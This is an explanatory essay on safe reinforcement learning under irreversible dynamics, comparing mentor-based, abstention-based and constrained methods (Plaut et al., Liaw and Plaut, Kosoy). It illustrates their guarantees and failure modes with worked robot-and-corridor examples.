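*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in an environment without resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent fails if it gets stuck in a trap the mentor would have avoided. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will outperform a safe but unskilled mentor, which Kosoy's agent can do.

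### Doing nothing when in doubt

Sometimes no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) lets the agent either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution can't always succeed. In a run of T steps where every situation is at a distance of T, a single test could lose about as much as the agent could gain in the whole run, but never testing might forfeit all of that gain.

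The algorithm abstains whenever the distance is above ln T, where T is the number of steps in the run. Within that distance, it divides situations into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. If a run lasts a million steps and one number describes each situation, the limit is 13.8 and each cell is 0.01 wide. With L = 1, a single mistake can lose about 14 points, which the algorithm is designed to tolerate in a run of that length.

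The agent's losses eventually become small relative to the length of the run, as long as the distribution of situations stays the same. But this can take a long time. With all constants set to 1 and every situation within the limit, the bound on the loss after a million steps is 1.9 points per step. Always abstaining has a better guarantee, since it gives up at most 1 point per step. After a trillion steps, the agent's bound falls to 0.08 points per step.

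The largest tolerable mistake also grows with the length of the run, from about 7 points in a thousand steps to 28 in a trillion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic if the run is long enough. This assumption makes sense for financial losses but not for injuries. Abstaining must also be safe at any moment, like the backup policies of automatic overseers, but a car that is already skidding has no safe way to abstain.

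### Hazards that the mentor misses

A mentor doesn't have to list any hazards. Plaut and colleagues' agent observes only the mentor's answers, never the probability of catastrophe, so the same behaviour meets the bound for every kind of harm that satisfies local generalization. If the mentor steers around the glass display out of habit, the robot can learn to do the same without being told that glass is a hazard.

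But the agent also copies the mentor's mistakes. Suppose the mentor sends every load through corridor B, where the robot breaks the display on one trip in ten. A robot that follows this advice perfectly has zero regret but only a 12% chance of completing 20 trips without breaking anything. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and colleagues likewise assume that people can trust the mentor not to cause the harm they want to avoid.

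Kosoy's guarantee is more fragile, because a single dangerous action by the advisor violates its first condition. The agent's rule can also magnify the mistake. Suppose a trip through corridor A has a 1% chance of ending in the lift shaft, and the advisor mistakenly uses A on one trip in a hundred. The first time the advisor uses A without an accident, the agent rules out every possible world in which A is a trap, since a safe advisor would never have gone there. If A gives more reward than B, the agent may then use A on every trip. This raises the risk from 0.01% to 1% per trip, and the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 trips falls from 90% to 0.004%.

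Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor, so it can't copy a mentor's blind spots, but it can learn only from its rewards. If breaking the display doesn't lower the reward, the agent has no reason to abstain.

### Advice that contradicts itself

Kosoy's advisor can give different answers in the same state, as long as every answer is safe. The agent learns that it has several safe options. But if the answers don't fit any world on the agent's list, it can no longer calculate the probabilities. Kosoy notes that the algorithm's behaviour can then be arbitrary.

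Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor has a fixed policy with one answer for each situation. Suppose two people share the job of mentoring the acid robot. One switches to corridor B when the tank is 0.6 full, while the other waits until 0.7. No single switching level fits both sets of answers. If the more cautious person is right, sending a 0.65 tank through A can add 0.05 to the risk of a spill, 500 times the allowance in the earlier calculation. Once the robot has recorded both answers for similar tanks, neither corridor looks unfamiliar, so it asks about them only on its random checks. Telling the robot who gave each answer would make the answers consistent but wouldn't show which person was right.

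The effect of wrong advice also depends on whether the errors have a pattern. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested this in tasks without irreparable harm. Random errors by an expert slowed learning and at worst made the advice useless. An adversarial expert could convince the learner that it was in a different world, leaving it worse off than if it had received no advice.

Even perfectly consistent advice can mislead an agent that misjudges which situations are similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. These are normally similar, but the agent would have to treat them as different if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm. The agent needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, not a complete theory of similarity, but even this is demanding. For example, a robot whose sensors can't detect water can't tell a wet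 floor from a dry one, so it has no reason to ask for help.

### What constrained methods need to know

Designers can do without a mentor if they already know exactly which actions are dangerous. Some constrained methods can also learn an unknown constraint without breaking it. According to Plaut and colleagues, the two methods closest to their own work assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be strictly safe, observes the safety costs, and gets periodic resets. The starting policy has to stay below the cost limit by a known margin, which the agent can use to explore.

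In the original corridor problem, always taking B has an expected cost of 0, which leaves a margin of 0.05 under the limit. The robot could try an unknown third corridor on one trip in twenty and still meet the limit, even if every trip there ended in a spill. If B had an expected cost of 0.04, the robot could try the new corridor on only about one trip in a hundred. The acid robot has no margin for exploring, because even one spill is too many.
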